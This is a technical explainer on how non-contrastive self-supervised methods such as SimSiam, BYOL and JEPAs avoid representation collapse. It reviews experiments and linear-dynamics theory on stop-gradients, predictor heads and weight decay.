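Chen and He ran two experiments to support the hypothesis that SimSiam is an alternating algorithm. If it is, it should still work when the targets are refreshed less often. In one of them, they computed targets in advance for 10 steps, 100 steps or a whole epoch. Every version learned well, and the 10-step and 100-step versions did better than SimSiam itself.

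The other experiment tested whether the predictor's job is to supply an average, by removing it and supplying the average another way. The target became a running average of each image's embedding, which retained 80% of its old value at each update. This version reached 55.0% accuracy without a predictor, against 0.1% with neither the predictor nor the running average.

Even if all four steps are right, they don't explain why training avoids collapse, because a constant output with every $\eta_x$ equal to that constant also brings the new loss to zero. Chen and He acknowledge this and call the absence of collapse an empirical observation. They guess that a randomly initialised network gives varied outputs, and that an algorithm that never updates all the vectors jointly has difficulty reaching a constant from there. The one-weight example counts against this as a general rule, because its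 outputs start out varied and alternation still takes them to zero.

### Does the predictor supply an average?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, disputed the last step of the argument. They noted that the running average replaces the target, which receives no gradient, while SimSiam's predictor acts on the other branch, which does. An experiment that averages the target therefore provides little evidence about the predictor.

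They then trained several variants with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so chance is 1%.

| Variant | Linear probe |
|---|---|
| SimSiam | 66.6% |
| Predictor moved to the target branch | 1% |
| Predictor on both branches | 1% |
| No predictor, target is a running average over time | 46.6% |
| No predictor, target is the average of 9 other views | 1% |
| No predictor, target is the average of 24 other views | 1% |

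The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. Averaging many views with the current network estimates the average much better than a single view does, yet the network collapsed completely. The one-weight example gives the same result. If the target is the exact average $wx$, the gradient is $w(1+s) - w = sw$, the same as with one noisy view. Removing noise from the target doesn't help because the harm comes from noise in the prediction's input, and target noise does no harm on average.

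The running average must therefore work for another reason. It contains outputs from earlier epochs, when the network had different weights, and this delay probably matters more than the averaging. But in the one-weight example, a delayed target only slows the shrinking, so delay doesn't fully explain why the average works either.

In the row with a predictor on both branches, the encoder and predictor together form a larger encoder with no predictor, so the halved gradient applies again. The run with the predictor on the target branch ended early because its loss became undefined, though Zhang and colleagues count it as a collapse.

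Zhang and colleagues also trained a second small network to map the predictor's output back to the embedding. SimSiam still worked with this inverse network in the target branch, though slightly worse. They argue that if the predictor output an average over views, no network could recover one particular view from it. This is weaker evidence, because a predictor could average partially and leave enough information for an approximate inverse.

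These experiments refute the claim about the predictor. The alternating description of the stop-gradient still holds, but it doesn't explain how collapse is avoided. Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation that splits the gradient into a part shared by all images and a part specific to each.

### Avoiding collapse without a stop-gradient

De Mello and colleagues asked whether the stop-gradient is indispensable or whether ordinary gradient descent just reaches the constant solution too quickly. They kept SimSiam's predictor, removed the stop-gradient, and replaced gradient descent with a sampling method, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method adds momentum and random noise to the updates, so it samples many settings of the weights, those with a low loss more often, instead of converging to the nearest minimum.

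De Mello and colleagues ran 16 versions on CIFAR-10, with four step sizes and four trajectory lengths, and collected 50,000 samples from each. Only the runs with the largest step size, 0.1, collapsed, and only after more than 10,000 samples. But the sampler did not match the accuracy of training with a stop-gradient. When they started it from the network with 80% accuracy, all but the smallest steps soon brought accuracy down to about 40%, the level of an untrained network. The sampler learned too little to be of much practical use, but it mostly avoided collapse, which suggests that collapse depends on the optimiser as well as the loss.

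A regularised method needs a stop-gradient less because its penalty already rules out the constant solution. *Laya* (2026), a model for brain recordings that uses LeJEPA's penalty, did not need the stop-gradient to prevent collapse, but removing it lowered accuracy on clinical tasks by 4.4 points after 10,000 training steps in a small model and by 13.1 points after 20,000 steps in a larger one.

### A model with exact solutions

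*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out where training can settle with and without a stop-gradient. The model has no encoder, and gradient descent updates the embeddings directly as free vectors. Each sample has an embedding $u$, each class label $i$ has an embedding $v_i$, and the loss pulls each sample and its label together as if they were two views of the same thing.

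If every sample clearly belongs to one class, nothing pulls different classes together, and each settles at its own point. Yao and colleagues let a fraction $r$ of the samples belong equally to all classes to model label noise, poor data or a network too weak to tell some inputs apart. These shared samples, with embeddings $s$, pull the labels toward one another. Samples first move quickly to their labels, and then all labels drift to a single point at a rate proportional to $r$.

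Next they added a matrix $W$, which acts as a linear predictor. It guesses labels from samples and samples from labels, with a stop-gradient on whatever it is guessing. Training comes to rest when

$$Wu_i = v_i, \qquad Ws = \bar v, \qquad Wv_i = (1-r)\,u_i + r s$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the label embeddings. Multiplying the last equation by $W$ and substituting the other two gives $W^2 v_i = (1-r)v_i + r\bar v$. Averaging this over all classes gives $W^2\bar v = \bar v$, and subtracting the average leaves

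$$W^2 (v_i - \bar v) = (1-r)(v_i - \bar v)$$

The classes can therefore stay apart if $W^2$ multiplies the differences between them by $1 - r$. If 10% of the samples are shared, $W$ has to shrink these differences by about 5%. The predictor then accounts for the pull towards the common centre, so the embeddings can stay where they are.

Without the stop-gradient, the equations have extra terms, and the classes can stay apart only if a certain matrix built from $W$ has a squared eigenvalue of $1/(1-r)$, or 1.11 in the same example. Yao and colleagues prove that this matrix's eigenvalues do not exceed 1 in magnitude for any $W$, so the only resting points are collapsed ones.

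Simulations matched both results. With the stop-gradient, the smallest distance between two labels usually levelled off above zero, and the eigenvalues of $W^2$ ended near 1, near $1-r$ or near 0. Without it, the distance fell towards zero in every setting. A small convolutional network that learned embeddings for handwritten digits and their labels behaved the same way over 200 epochs. Its training accuracy stayed high with the stop-gradient, but without it the accuracy rose and then declined while the loss kept falling.

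The model leaves out weight decay, momentum and the randomness of small batches. It also shows only that separated equilibria exist. Collapsed equilibria remain even with the stop-gradient, and Yao and colleagues warn that noise in ordinary training can occasionally push a run into one.

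## The prediction head

Without a predictor, also called a prediction head, a stop-gradient only halves the gradient, and the network still collapses. BYOL and SimSiam therefore depend on the predictor as much as on the stop-gradient.

Both branches have a projector, but only the online branch has a predictor. The two modules are easy to confuse, and in BYOL they have the same layers.

The predictor can be very simple. When Grill and colleagues replaced BYOL's two-layer predictor with a single matrix, accuracy after 300 epochs fell only from 72.5% to 71.5%.

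### The conditional-variance argument

Grill and colleagues suggest why the predictor might keep the network from producing a constant output. Let $z$ be the online network's embedding of one view, $t$ the target network's embedding of the other, and $q$ the predictor.

1. The predictor learns to minimise the average squared distance between $q(z)$ and $t$. The best guess at $t$ is its average over all cases with the same $z$, the conditional mean:
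$$q^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[t \mid z]$$
2. With this predictor, the remaining loss is the spread of $t$ around that mean, summed over the channels $i$ of the embedding. This is the conditional variance:
$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q^*(z) - t \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(t_i \mid z)$$
3. A change in the online network's weights changes $z$, and it also changes which predictor is best. The second effect has no influence on the gradient, because the loss is flat around the best predictor (a result called the envelope theorem). BYOL's update, which ignores this effect, therefore follows the gradient of the conditional variance exactly.
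4. Extra information $u$ can't increase the conditional variance on average, so discarding information can't reduce it:
$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(t_i \mid z, u) \le \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(t_i \mid z)$$
A constant $z$ contains no information, so it leaves the whole variance of $t$ unexplained, which is the worst possible case.

If the online embedding of a dog's head encodes only that the picture shows an animal, the predictor's best prediction for the other view is the average embedding of all animals. If the embedding also encodes that the animal is a dog, the prediction improves and the loss falls.

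In slides on the method, Grill and colleagues add that the network can reduce the conditional variance in two ways. It can make the targets less varied, which leads to collapse, or make the online embedding more informative. The stop-gradient blocks the first. The moving average then passes the new information on to the target network.

Grill and colleagues hypothesize that the constant solutions are unstable. Their derivation leaves out the scaling of embeddings to length one, but this simplification seems acceptable because BYOL still reached 67.4% without that scaling.

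Richemond, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *The Edge of Orthogonality*, give a geometric version for linear predictors. Put the online embeddings of a batch into a matrix $Z$ with one row per image, and the targets into a matrix $T$ of the same shape. A linear predictor can only output combinations of the columns of $Z$. With the best one, the loss is the part of $T$ that no such combination can reproduce:

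$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T - Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top T \rVert^2$$

If $Z$ has collapsed to a few directions, its columns can reproduce little of a varied target $T$. The online network can lower the loss by changing those columns to reproduce more of $T$.

### What the argument does not guarantee

The earlier one-weight example, with encoder weight $w$, predictor weight $p$ and view noise of variance $s$, shows a gap in the argument. The average gradient on the encoder's weight was

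$$g_w = wp\,(p(1+s) - 1)$$

The gradient is zero at the best predictor, $p = 1/(1+s)$. An optimal predictor therefore stops the weight from shrinking, but it doesn't push a small weight back up, because $wx_1$ contains the same information for every non-zero $w$ and the conditional variance rises only at $w = 0$. Collapse is neither attractive nor unstable in this example, and weight decay would still shrink the weight to zero.

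*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) gives another argument that collapse is unstable. Cropping removes information, so even the best predictor makes some error, and the paper infers that a gradient remains when the network is close to collapse. In the one-weight example, however, the error stays positive while the average gradient on the weight is zero, so a remaining error is not enough to push a network away from collapse.

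The argument also requires the best predictor at every step. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* splits the loss of an arbitrary predictor into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q(z) - t \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert q(z) - \mathbb{E}[t \mid z] \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(t_i \mid z)$$

The first part is the predictor's error. If it isn't zero, the encoder can also lower the loss by adjusting its embeddings to suit a poor predictor, which the conditional-variance argument doesn't cover. In the one-weight example, the weight shrinks whenever $p$ is above its best value and grows whenever $p$ is below it.

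The predictor's learning speed therefore matters. If the predictor learns $\alpha$ times as fast as the encoder, the two gradients keep $w^2 - p^2/\alpha$ constant throughout training. With $s = 0.1$ and a predictor that starts at $p = 1$, the best value of $p$ is 0.909, and $w^2$ falls by $0.174/\alpha$ by the time $p$ reaches it. The weight stays above zero if it starts above 0.42 when both learn equally fast, or above 0.13 when the predictor learns ten times as fast. A weight that starts lower reaches zero before $p$ reaches 0.909.

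Finally, the argument only protects information that the targets already contain. If the target network gives poodles and labradors the same embedding, the online network loses nothing by doing the same. This can go wrong in *H-JEPA* (2026), a model that predicts the next frame of a video from the current frame and an action. A background that never changes is perfectly predictable, so an encoder that records only the background gets a very low loss. In all fifteen runs of one experiment, replacing the true actions with those from another episode changed the predictions by less than 5%. According to the paper, the collapsed runs had a stop-gradient but lacked a near-optimal predictor. Even an optimal predictor might not have helped at that stage, because the online network can match targets that record only the background without recording anything else.

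### Removing, freezing and speeding up the predictor

Grill et al. (BYOL) and Chen and He (SimSiam) each tested the predictor on ImageNet by changing one thing at a time. The BYOL networks trained for 300 epochs and the SimSiam networks for 100, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.

| Method | Change | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | none | 72.5% |
| BYOL | no predictor | 0.2% |
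| BYOL | no moving average | 0.3% |
| BYOL | no moving average, predictor learns 2 times faster | 62.8% |
| BYOL | no moving average, predictor learns 10 times faster | 66.9% |
| BYOL | no moving average, best linear predictor computed for each batch | 50.3% |
| SimSiam | none | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | no predictor | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | predictor frozen at random weights | 1.5% |
| SimSiam | predictor's learning rate not reduced over time | 68.1% |

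Removing the predictor makes both methods collapse, but only because nothing else prevents it. When Grill and colleagues added negative pairs to BYOL's loss, the network scored 70.9% with the predictor and 70.7% without it.

The 0.3% figure for BYOL without its moving average is doubtful. Elsewhere in the same paper, a run with the predictor and the stop-gradient but no moving average scored 5.5%, and the 0.3% comes from a run in which the gradient also flowed through the target. The network learned very little in both runs.

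Raising the predictor's learning rate made the moving average unnecessary, though accuracy stayed more than five points below full BYOL. To test whether faster learning in general was the cause, Grill and colleagues also raised the projector's learning rate. With both at ten times the normal rate, accuracy was only 8.3% and varied widely between runs. Accuracy exceeded 60% in every setting where the predictor learned at least twice as fast as the projector, but never exceeded 21% when their rates were equal. So the relative speed matters, as in the one-weight example. Grill and colleagues suggest that the moving average helps for the same reason, since slowly changing targets let the predictor stay near its optimum.

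The predictor doesn't always need to learn faster than the encoder. In SimSiam's 67.7% run, both learned at the same rate, and SimSiam has no moving average. But SimSiam also uses a different optimiser, a smaller batch and a predictor with a narrow hidden layer, and these experiments don't show which difference matters.

The network with the frozen predictor failed to train rather than collapsed, so its low score tells us little about collapse.

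In the last row, Chen and He kept the predictor's learning rate constant instead of reducing it towards zero by the end of training, as is usual, and gained 0.4 points. They suggest that the predictor should keep adapting to the latest embeddings, and that there is no point in letting it settle before the embeddings do. The gain is small, but it fits the view that the predictor has to keep up with the encoder.

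### Computing the best predictor exactly

If optimality is what prevents collapse, computing the best predictor should work at least as well as training one. For a linear predictor this is an ordinary regression of the targets on the online embeddings, with the solution

$$P^* = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top T$$

Grill and colleagues computed this matrix for each batch and dropped the moving average. They report 50.3% in the slides and 52.5% in the main text. The network did not collapse completely, which supports their hypothesis, but the result is far below the 66.9% reached with a fast trained predictor. The 50.3% run used embeddings of only 16 numbers, but this doesn't explain much of the gap, because full BYOL reached 69.9% with embeddings of that size.

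Tian and colleagues found a larger gap on STL-10, a set of small photographs with ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and estimated the regression from running averages. The regression predictor reached about 41% accuracy with a moving-average teacher and 39% without one, compared with 74% to 75% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent. Computing the regression less often made the results worse.

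These experiments count against the idea that the exact optimum is the ideal predictor, but they don't show that optimality is harmful. Richemond and colleagues point out that the embeddings vary along few directions early in training. This makes the matrix $Z^\top Z$ almost impossible to invert reliably, so the computed predictor may be far from the true optimum. They used approximate formulas to avoid the inversion and kept the teacher. Their best versions reached 68.8% after 100 epochs and 72.2% after 300, compared with 67.6% and 71.5% for a trained linear predictor.

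Research on agents that learn to act uses a similar method, but the model predicts the next state of the environment instead of a second view. According to *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), the predictor should learn faster than the encoder to prevent collapse, and theorists study the ideal case in which the predictor reaches its optimum before each encoder step. If the encoder also starts with perpendicular weight vectors, its updates steadily lower a fixed objective. BYOL's joint updates of the encoder and predictor have no such objective in general, so the ideal case is much easier to analyse than real training.

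### How a predictor can help weak features

A network can also fail by learning one dominant feature many times. Wen and Li (2022) explain in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* how a predictor could prevent this even if it is not optimal.

In one experiment, the predictor was a matrix that started as the identity, so at first it passed the embedding through unchanged. Only the off-diagonal weights, which mix one channel into another, were trained. On three datasets of small photographs, this restricted predictor worked about as well as a standard two-layer one. The off-diagonal weights rose early in training and later fell.

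This is surprising because an identity predictor is the same as no predictor. The online and target branches start out identical, and any protection against collapse must come from the off-diagonal weights.

Wen and Li then analyse a simple case mathematically. Each artificial image consists of patches. Some patches contain one of two features, a strong one $v_1$ or a weak one $v_2$, and the rest contain noise. Two views of an image share no patches, so noise can't help to match them, but either feature can. The encoder has two neurons, and neuron $j$ adds up $(w_j \cdot X_p)^3$ over all patches $X_p$, where $w_j$ is its weight vector. Call the neurons' outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$. The predictor mixes them:

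$$F_1 = f_1 + E_{12} f_2, \qquad F_2 = f_2 + E_{21} f_1$$

Both branches then apply batch normalisation, which rescales each output to mean zero and variance one across the batch and so rules out a constant output. The two neurons can still learn the same feature, which is dimensional collapse.

Training goes through four phases.

1. One neuron, say the first, happens to start closer to the strong feature and learns it.
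2. The weight $E_{21}$ grows. The second output can now match its target on images with the strong feature by borrowing the first neuron's response, so the second neuron has less need to learn that feature itself. Wen and Li call this the *substitution effect*.
3. The second neuron learns the weak feature faster than the strong one, which is the *acceleration effect*. The stop-gradient matters here because the target for the second output is $f_2$ alone, without the borrowed signal. Normalisation matters because it divides $F_2$ by its spread. In the gradient for each feature, this creates a factor that grows with the borrowed amount of the *other* feature. The borrowed signal is mostly the strong feature, so the factor is large for the weak one.
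4. Once each neuron has its own feature, borrowing no longer helps, and the off-diagonal weights return to zero.

The theorem states that, with probability approaching one as the input dimension $d$ grows, one neuron learns the strong feature and the other learns the weak one. The correlation between their outputs is at most of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. Without the predictor, both neurons learn the strong feature and the correlation is within order $1/\sqrt{d}$ of ±1. The network gets close to the lowest possible loss with or without the predictor, so the loss doesn't distinguish the two cases.

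In the theorem, the predictor ends as the identity, and Richemond and colleagues also show that the best linear predictor approaches the identity if the prediction error goes to zero. But a predictor fixed at the identity throughout training gives much worse features. The predictor therefore helps before it reaches the identity, and explanations that look only at the end of training miss this.

The theorem covers only two features, two neurons and a cubic activation, and it uses batch normalisation instead of scaling embeddings to length one, as BYOL and SimSiam do. Because batch normalisation already excludes constant outputs, the theorem doesn't explain how a predictor prevents complete collapse. The off-diagonal weights returned to zero in only some of the experiments on real images. The proof also requires the predictor to learn more slowly than the encoder, which is nearly the opposite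 of the condition that kept BYOL from collapsing without its teacher. Wen and Li conjecture that equal rates would work under different assumptions about noise.

### Optimal, trained or well initialised

Researchers still disagree about what the predictor needs to work. It doesn't seem to need to be strictly optimal. Wen and Li's slow predictor is evidence of this, and Zhang and colleagues also found that a single trainable bias is enough to prevent collapse in SimSiam. This predictor adds the same vector to every embedding, so in general it can't approximate the conditional mean. They attribute its success to a gradient component that pushes embeddings away from their average. This can stop all embeddings from converging on one point, but learning good features may require more.

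In these experiments, a predictor fails if it stays frozen at either a random initialisation or the identity. Initialisation still matters, because in the one-weight example it determines whether the encoder's weight collapses to zero. Linear models make it clearer when a bias towards the identity helps.

Training the predictor by gradient descent is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent collapse. Richemond and colleagues, among others, set the predictor directly from data statistics, and this works. Tian and colleagues trained a linear predictor but forced its matrix to be symmetric, so that channel 3 influenced the guess for channel 5 as much as channel 5 influenced the guess for channel 3. Without a teacher, this constraint cut ImageNet accuracy from 68.1% to 0.1%. With a teacher, the symmetric predictor did slightly better than the ordinary one on STL-10 (75.1% against 74.5%). Wen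 and Li's mechanism depends on one neuron influencing another without being influenced in return, which is consistent with the failure without a teacher but not with the success with one.

The evidence best supports a weaker condition, that the predictor must adapt quickly enough to keep up with the changing embeddings. Tian and colleagues also report that a symmetric predictor works without a teacher if it learns faster. It is unclear how close to optimal the predictor has to be, because the BYOL experiments varied its learning rate but did not measure its distance from the best predictor.

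## Linear models of when training escapes collapse

In the one-weight example, whether the encoder's weight shrank to zero depended on the weights' starting values and how fast the predictor learned. Tian and colleagues derived similar equations for a whole linear network with weight decay. Much of the later theory of BYOL, SimSiam and JEPAs builds on their model.

### From matrices to single directions

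As before, the encoder is a matrix $A$ and the predictor a matrix $B$. Training minimises half the squared distance between $BAx_1$ and $Ax_2$, this time with a stop-gradient on $Ax_2$. If the gradient steps are very small, the weights change as

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \alpha\,\big(A\Sigma_{\text{data}} - BA(\Sigma_{\text{data}} + \Sigma_{\text{alt}})\big)A^\top - hB$$

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = B^\top\big(A\Sigma_{\text{data}} - BA(\Sigma_{\text{data}} + \Sigma_{\text{alt}})\big) - hA$$

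Here $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ is the covariance between images, $\Sigma_{\text{alt}}$ is the covariance that alterations add within one image, $\alpha$ is the predictor's learning speed relative to the encoder's, and $h$ is the strength of weight decay. $\Sigma_{\text{alt}}$ appears only in the term that multiplies the network's input $x_1$ by itself. It is absent from the term that multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ because the noise in the two is independent and averages out.

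In these equations every weight affects every other. To simplify them, Tian and colleagues assume that images vary equally in all input directions, with variance 1, and that alterations add noise of variance $s$ in all of them. They also force $B$ to be symmetric. They then prove that, under a condition on the weights, the eigenvectors of $B$ turn towards the eigenvectors of $AA^\top$, the correlation matrix of the embeddings. Once the two sets coincide, each shared eigenvector evolves independently of the rest. If $p$ is the predictor's eigenvalue in one such direction and $w^2$ is the variance of the embeddings along it, then

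$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha w^2\big(1-(1+s)p\big) - hp, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = wp\big(1-(1+s)p\big) - hw$$

These are the equations of the one-weight example with weight decay added, so the example describes one direction of a larger embedding. Collapse is complete if all directions shrink to zero and dimensional if only some do.

Real networks partly behave as the linear models predict. When Tian and colleagues trained BYOL with a ResNet-18 and a linear predictor on STL-10, the predictor gradually became symmetric and its eigenvectors lined up with those of the correlation matrix. Some eigenvalues grew during training while others shrank towards zero.

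### One direction in numbers

The difference $w^2 - p^2/\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2ht}$, so weight decay gradually erases the effect of the starting values. When both networks learn equally fast ($\alpha = 1$), $w$ and $p$ end up the same size. Setting $w = p$ leaves a single equation:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2\big(1-(1+s)p\big) - hp$$

Take $s = 0.25$, so that the noise factor $1+s$ is 1.25, and $h = 0.1$. The right side is zero at $p = 0$ and wherever $1.25p^2 - p + 0.1 = 0$, which gives

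$$p = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{0.5}}{2.5} \approx 0.117 \ \text{ and } \ 0.683$$

| Predictor strength $p$ | Push from the loss, $p^2(1-1.25p)$ | Pull from weight decay, $0.1p$ | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0023 | 0.0050 | −0.0027 |
| 0.117 | 0.0117 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0563 | 0.0300 | +0.0263 |
| 0.683 | 0.0683 | 0.0683 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1013 | 0.0900 | −0.1913 |

A direction that starts below 0.117 shrinks to zero, and one that starts above it moves to 0.683 and stays there. This happens because, when $p$ is small, the push from the loss falls with the square of $p$, while weight decay falls only in proportion to $p$. If an embedding has directions that start at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, the first disappears and the other two end up equally strong.

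The push per unit of $p$ is $p(1-1.25p)$, which peaks at 0.2 when $p = 0.4$. If $h$ exceeds 0.2, weight decay is stronger than the push at every value of $p$, and collapse is the only outcome. For general $s$, the limit on $h$ is $1/(4(1+s))$.

In this model, small disturbances to a constant solution die out when there is weight decay, so the network avoids collapse by starting far enough from it. Grill and colleagues had hoped instead that constant solutions would be unstable. Without weight decay, small positive values of $p$ do grow, but slowly, since their growth rate is only about $p$.

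The learned state also depends on the predictor staying below its optimum, here $p = 0.8$. Its value of 0.683 is about 15% too low, and the resulting push of 0.1 on the encoder exactly balances weight decay. The conditional-variance argument leaves out this effect.

Another problem with a fast predictor is that it solves the task before the encoder has moved far. Without weight decay, $w^2 - p^2/\alpha$ stays constant, so if $w$ and $p$ both start at 0.1 and $p$ rises to 0.8, the encoder's final weight is 0.80 for $\alpha = 1$, 0.27 for $\alpha = 10$ and 0.13 for $\alpha = 100$. Tian and colleagues use this to explain why computing the regression predictor exactly worked so badly in their experiments.

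Weight decay can also improve accuracy. On STL-10, a BYOL network with a linear predictor reached 74.5% accuracy after 100 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0004, and 70.6% with none. According to the model, weight decay ties the encoder's strength to the predictor's, so the encoder also learns which directions the augmentations disturb.

Tian and colleagues also tested the model on a symmetric predictor without a teacher, which reached only 36.6% accuracy on STL-10 with the usual weight decay and 43.0% with none. They reasoned that eigenvectors would align more easily if the predictor grew more slowly than the encoder. When they applied weight decay to the predictor alone, accuracy rose to 71.1%.

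### Which features survive

The limit $1/(4(1+s))$ depends on the noise, so one value of $h$ can remove some features and keep others. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision*, studied a linear network in which the alterations change some input directions and leave the rest alone. A direction collapses if

$$s > \frac{1}{4h} - 1$$

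With $h = 0.1$ the limit is 1.5. If alterations change a photograph's tint by a variance of 2 and the dog's shape by 0.25, the network loses tint and can keep shape. Wang and colleagues prove that with a suitable $h$ and a large enough initialization, the encoder learns to keep exactly the directions that the alterations don't change. A later task that depends only on those directions then needs labelled examples in proportion to their number, rather than to the input dimension.

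In their experiments on STL-10, accuracy rose and then fell as weight decay increased, as expected. After 300 epochs, it was 78.5% without weight decay, 82.0% at 0.0004, 80.3% at 0.001 and 58.5% at 0.01. On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay left fewer large eigenvalues in the correlation matrix.

Noise can also change the order in which a network learns its features. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, compared linear networks of several layers trained as JEPAs with the same networks trained to reconstruct the input. They describe each feature by its regression coefficient,

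$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[xy]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}$$

where $x$ is the feature in the visible part and $y$ is the same feature in the part to predict. In the example above, $\rho = 1/(1+s) = 0.8$. The JEPAs learned features with a high $\rho$ first, whereas reconstruction was mostly indifferent to $\rho$. This could explain why JEPAs tend to favour predictable content over unpredictable detail.

The one-layer equation shows where the preference comes from. Without weight decay, the time needed to grow from a small start $p_0$ is roughly

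$$t \approx \frac{1}{p_0} + (1+s)\log\frac{1}{p_0}$$

plus terms that don't depend on $p_0$. Growing from 0.01 to 0.25 takes about 100 units of time for $s = 0.25$ and about 104 for $s = 1$, so the less noisy feature is only slightly ahead. The advantage grows with the number of layers $L$. *CaMBRAIN* (2026), a model for continuous brain recordings, restates the theorem and gives the leading term as $p_0^{-(2L-1)/L}$, with smaller terms that contain $1/\rho$ and become more important with depth. It uses the result only as motivation for its own training scheme, because its encoder is not linear.

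### Setting the predictor without training it

If every direction ends up with $w^2$ proportional to $p^2$, a program can set the predictor directly from the embeddings. Tian and colleagues call this method DirectPred. It works in three steps:

1. Keep a moving average of the correlation matrix of the predictor's inputs.
2. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues $f_j$ of that matrix.
3. Give the predictor the same eigenvectors and the eigenvalues $p_j = \sqrt{f_j} + \epsilon \max_i f_i$.

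The small term with $\epsilon$ strengthens the weak directions, so that they learn faster.

Wang and colleagues simplified this to DirectCopy, in which the predictor is the correlation matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue, plus $\epsilon$ times the identity. This avoids the compute-intensive step of finding eigenvectors. The table combines both papers' linear-probe results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

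| Predictor | 60 epochs | 100 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained | 64.7% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Linear, trained | 59.4% | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| DirectPred | 64.4% | 68.5% | 72.4% |
| DirectCopy | not tested | 68.8% | not tested |

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, DirectPred beat a trained linear predictor by 5 points after 60 epochs and by 2.5 points after 300, and it nearly matched BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. But in Wang and colleagues' 100-epoch runs, which used different training settings, the trained linear predictor did just as well as DirectPred. DirectPred's advantage therefore seems to depend on the training settings. The safer conclusion is that a predictor computed from the model's formula works about as well as a trained one. (The 66.5% for two layers comes from Chen and He.)

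On smaller datasets the choice of formula can matter more. After 500 epochs on STL-10, DirectCopy reached 83.0%, DirectPred 78.9% and a trained linear predictor 75.3%. On CIFAR-10 all three were between 89.3% and 89.6%.

Tian and colleagues subtracted a constant from the eigenvalues before taking the square root, so that weak directions had a predictor strength of zero. With a constant of 0.1, accuracy on STL-10 averaged 46.6%, compared with 76.8% without the subtraction, and varied widely between runs. The model predicts this result if a predictor strength of zero traps a direction in the collapsed state.

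Wang and colleagues varied $\epsilon$. In their linear model without noise, a direction's strength $\lambda$ changes as

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \lambda\,\big(u - u^2 - h\big), \qquad u = \lambda^2 + \epsilon$$

With $h = 0.1$, the bracket is positive for $u$ between 0.113 and 0.887. An $\epsilon$ of 0.2 therefore lets a direction grow from any starting size, but an $\epsilon$ above 0.887 makes every direction collapse. The upper limit of this range is below 1 for any positive weight decay. On STL-10, accuracy after 300 epochs was 82.0% with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 31.1% with $\epsilon = 1$. The CIFAR-10 results matched the model less closely, since accuracy with $\epsilon = 1$ rose from 57.4% after 100 epochs to 83.2% after 300.

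### When the loss ignores length

The equations so far use squared distance, but BYOL and SimSiam scale their outputs to length one. Bao (2023), in *Feature Normalization Prevents Collapse of Non-contrastive Learning Dynamics*, derived the corresponding equation for the cosine loss, in which the strict limit on weight decay disappears.

When outputs are normalized to length one, only their direction affects the loss. A given change in the weights turns a short vector further than a long one, so the gradient grows as the weights shrink. Suppose weight decay is strong enough that collapse is the only stable state. The weights then shrink, and the gradient grows until it can again balance weight decay. At that point a stable state without collapse reappears, and the weights can settle there.

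Bao simulated a linear SimSiam network with a weight decay 50 times the default. The equation for the predictor's largest eigenvalue had only a collapsed state until about epoch 2,200, when a learned state appeared. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with heavier than usual weight decay also stayed above the 10% accuracy of complete collapse. The derivation of the equation assumes very wide layers, a symmetric predictor and Gaussian data.

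It is less clear how much the scaling matters in practice. Bao reports that BYOL and SimSiam collapse immediately with plain squared distance, but Grill and colleagues got 67.4% from BYOL without scaling.

Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2023), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, asked what the embeddings converge to under each loss. They assume a predictor computed from the correlation matrix, as in DirectPred, and average out the noise. With squared distance, the embeddings along direction $m$ grow at a rate proportional to

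$$p_m(1 - p_m)$$

so every direction that starts above zero approaches $p_m = 1$. With the cosine loss, the rate is proportional to

$$p_m \sum_{k \neq m} p_k\,(p_k - p_m)$$

For two directions with strengths 0.5 and 0.1, this gives −0.02 for the stronger and +0.02 for the weaker. The stronger shrinks and the weaker grows until they are equal, but the loss does not fix their final size. Halvagal and colleagues call both effects *implicit variance regularisation*, because training controls the variance of each direction although the loss has no term for it.

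Both formulas begin with a factor $p_m$. A direction with strength 0.01 therefore learns a hundred times more slowly than it would without that factor. The factor arises because the gradient passes back through the predictor on its way to the encoder. Halvagal and colleagues removed it with a modified loss, IsoLoss, which for squared distance is

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert z_1 - \text{stopgrad}(z_2 + z_1 - Bz_1) \rVert^2$$

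The two copies of $z_1$ cancel, so the value of the loss is still half the squared distance between $Bz_1$ and $z_2$. But the gradient now reaches $z_1$ without passing through $B$.

In the one-direction example with $p = w$, this changes the equation to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w(1 - 1.25w) - 0.1w = w(0.9 - 1.25w)$$

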